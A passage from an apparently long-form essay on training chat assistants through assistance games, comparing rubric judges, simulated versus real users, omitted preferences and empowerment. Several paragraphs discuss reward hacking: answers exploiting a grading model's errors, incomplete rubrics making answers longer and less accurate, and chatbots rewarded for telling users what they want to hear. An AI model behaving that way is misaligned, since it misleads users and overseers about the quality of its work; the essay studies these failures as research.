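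The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to errors it should avoid or claims the judge had to verify. Such a rubric creates a strong incentive for a model that can't ask what the reader needs to add more material. The answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate, which resembles a mild case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes. Mahmoud and colleagues call this explanation correlational, and their checkers were language models, so the study can't show that patients or doctors would prefer the original answers.

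These findings also cast some doubt on the gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported. They used GPT-4o-mini both to reward their model and to grade it on HealthBench, so part of the improvement may come from answers that exploit that judge's errors. Their relative gains of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions are harder to explain that way.

Tests are harder to game than a language model's judgment, though a program can still pass them without doing what its user wanted. Developers can combine the two. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which using tests for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

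*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead takes the reward from the simulated user. An assistant with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way met more of a benchmark's criteria than one trained with an external judge, and its training took much less computing power. This fits the idea that the human and the assistant share one reward. But if the reward depends on what the simulated user has noticed, the shop owner's faulty program could again receive the full reward.

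### Simulated users and real ones

The game also needs a model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to play the user, "possibly with additional fine-tuning on abundant real human chat data". Suh and colleagues' experiment indicates that the fine-tuning matters a great deal. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a language model that was instructed to act like a person, and another trained with the same language model after it had been fine-tuned to predict what real users typed in a large collection of chats.

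| Tested with | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the model of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-player (score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The model of real users (score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A model of other users from a later period (score out of 100) | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| 283 real people (how often they preferred it to the untrained version) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

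Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with the same role-player, but real people couldn't tell the difference. Suh and colleagues attribute this to the role-player's tidy, cooperative messages. Real users leave things out, change direction and get annoyed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models trained as assistants are poor at playing users, and that assistants did worse with a more realistic simulated user.

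Using a larger language model as the role-player brought no significant improvement, even when the researchers gave it varied personalities. A larger simulator of real users did help. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator beat the untrained version 67.9% of the time, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator beat it 75.0% of the time. The comparison of human models in Minecraft was consistent with these results.

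Yet Wu and colleagues and Pranav M R and colleagues both trained their assistants with role-players, and both assistants helped real people. A role-player may be good enough when the user only has to answer factual questions about a picture. The difference from Wu and colleagues' results is harder to explain, because their participants also wrote documents. The two studies used different assistants, training tasks and rewards, any of which could be responsible.

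A simulator fitted to real chats solves only part of the problem of modelling the human. It reproduces what people typed, including their mistakes, but the chats don't record what people wanted. In Suh and colleagues' design, a language model fills that gap by summarising each user's aim. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that chats alone, however many there are, couldn't show that the summaries are right.

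### What the task leaves out

Suppose some of the shop owner's customers have asked not to receive her emails. One of them appears twice in the list, and only the older entry records his request. A program that keeps only the newer entry will erase the request, and she will start emailing him again. This would embarrass her, but she never thought to mention such requests and no test covers them, so the assistant earns a reward of 1 whether or not its program preserves them.

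A careful assistant might ask about preferences that θ omits. But the simulated user knows only what θ specifies, so she has no such preference to report, and asking reduces the reward by 5%. Training in this game would therefore teach the assistant not to ask. In the image experiment, the simulated user is likewise instructed not to give answers that the description doesn't support. An assistant scores better when its questions match the task descriptions more closely, but this also makes it less likely to discover anything the descriptions omit.

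Adding a test for unsubscribed customers would fix this case. If the test appeared in a tenth of the tasks, an assistant that ignored the issue would have an expected reward of 0.9 instead of 1, so addressing the issue would be worth an extra exchange. But somebody has to think of the test, just as somebody had to think of scrap in the office-supplies game. Real chats are a better source of tasks than a designer's imagination because they include complaints about things nobody foresaw, though a one-line summary of what each user wanted may leave those complaints out.

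The customer who unsubscribed raises a different problem, because his wishes conflict with those of an owner who would rather email everyone. Suppose emailing 200 such people benefits her by 1 and harms each of them by 0.01. The total harm is 2, but a judge given only her task will still give the assistant full marks. To include the customers, the designer has to decide how heavily to weight their annoyance against her sales. The assistant can't learn that weight from her messages, however well it interprets them. None of the designs in the table above includes one, since each simulates one user and scores the assistant on that user's task.

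The game does avoid one problem with conflicting users. In the admissions example, pooling everyone's choices let high-income students outvote low-income ones. If each conversation has its own θ, a low-income student's conversation succeeds only if it helps her. The assistant can find out which kind of student it is talking to if the collection contains both kinds.

### Is an explicit θ necessary?

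Russell's argument for assistance games extends beyond training chatbots. In an interview for *TI pioneer*, published by ERR Novaator, the science desk of Estonia's public broadcaster, he criticises the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine maximises a given measure of performance. He argues that this works for finding a route or winning a game but fails in the real world because nobody can put everything that matters into one measure. According to the interview's summary, current chatbots tell users what they want to hear because training rewards them for pleasing people. His alternative, as summarised there, is a machine that is never completely sure of its goal and, where it lacks knowledge, acts in the interests of all humanity and not just one user.

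By that standard, the conversational game is only a partial success. The assistant is uncertain about θ, but J is a single fixed measure of performance, and training pushes the assistant to maximise it. Suh and colleagues average the scores of two judges, which makes J less erratic but leaves the assistant just as certain of it. Designers could instead pick a different judge for each conversation and tell only the simulated user which standards apply. The assistant would then have a reason to ask what the user counts as a good result, though it would still be certain that the user's standards were among those the designers had supplied.

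According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would need to make their systems millions of times safer. He doesn't claim that a better method would be enough.

Other researchers think that language models have made much of this machinery unnecessary. Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to suffice. He argues that a model trained on human writing "understands human values fairly innately", so nobody has to write those values down as parameters. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly says that models inherit many humanlike motivations from this training. Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude depend on this understanding, since words like "helpful" and "harmless" can guide only a model that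 has learned what they mean.

This is a strong reply to the worry that someone must define a feature for a brother's happiness or for wasted wire, but a weaker one to the question of what a particular user wants. In Pranav M R and colleagues' experiment, the pretrained model could guess only 14.8% of the missing details, and it recovered most of them only after learning to ask. The details of a photograph are harder to guess than the fact that people dislike losing their customers' records. But even for broad values, Zhang and colleagues found that language models' answers covered well under half of the range among people. Pretraining seems to provide a good prior, but an assistant still needs evidence about the individual user.

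Understanding people's values also doesn't guarantee that a model will act on them. Mahmoud and colleagues began with a pretrained model that presumably had some idea of what a clear and accurate medical answer looks like, but training it on incomplete rubrics made its answers longer and less accurate. Some researchers quoted in Transformer are cautious for a related reason. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman.

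The two positions are closer than they look. Laidlaw and colleagues' outline needs a pretrained model to simulate the user, judge the result and understand the task descriptions. An explicit θ appears only during training, where it defines the simulated user's goal and the judge's criteria, so nobody has to write one for the real shop owner after training ends.

An assistant might also help people without inferring any reward. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues proposed training assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence what happens next. Such an assistant could clear obstacles out of her way without knowing where she was going. For the shop owner, it might keep a copy of the original list and add a setting for which entries to delete, so she could still get whatever she wanted. This approach avoids the problem of a misspecified reward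 family because it doesn't use one.

Empowerment replaces that assumption with another, since the designer has to say which outcomes count as influence. For example, ten ways to format the list shouldn't count as much as one way to recover a lost customer. Empowerment also doesn't determine which entry the assistant should keep when the owner wants the job finished rather than another setting to choose. Giving her more control isn't always better for other people, either. The program that gives her the most influence would let her email everyone on the list, including the man who asked her to stop.
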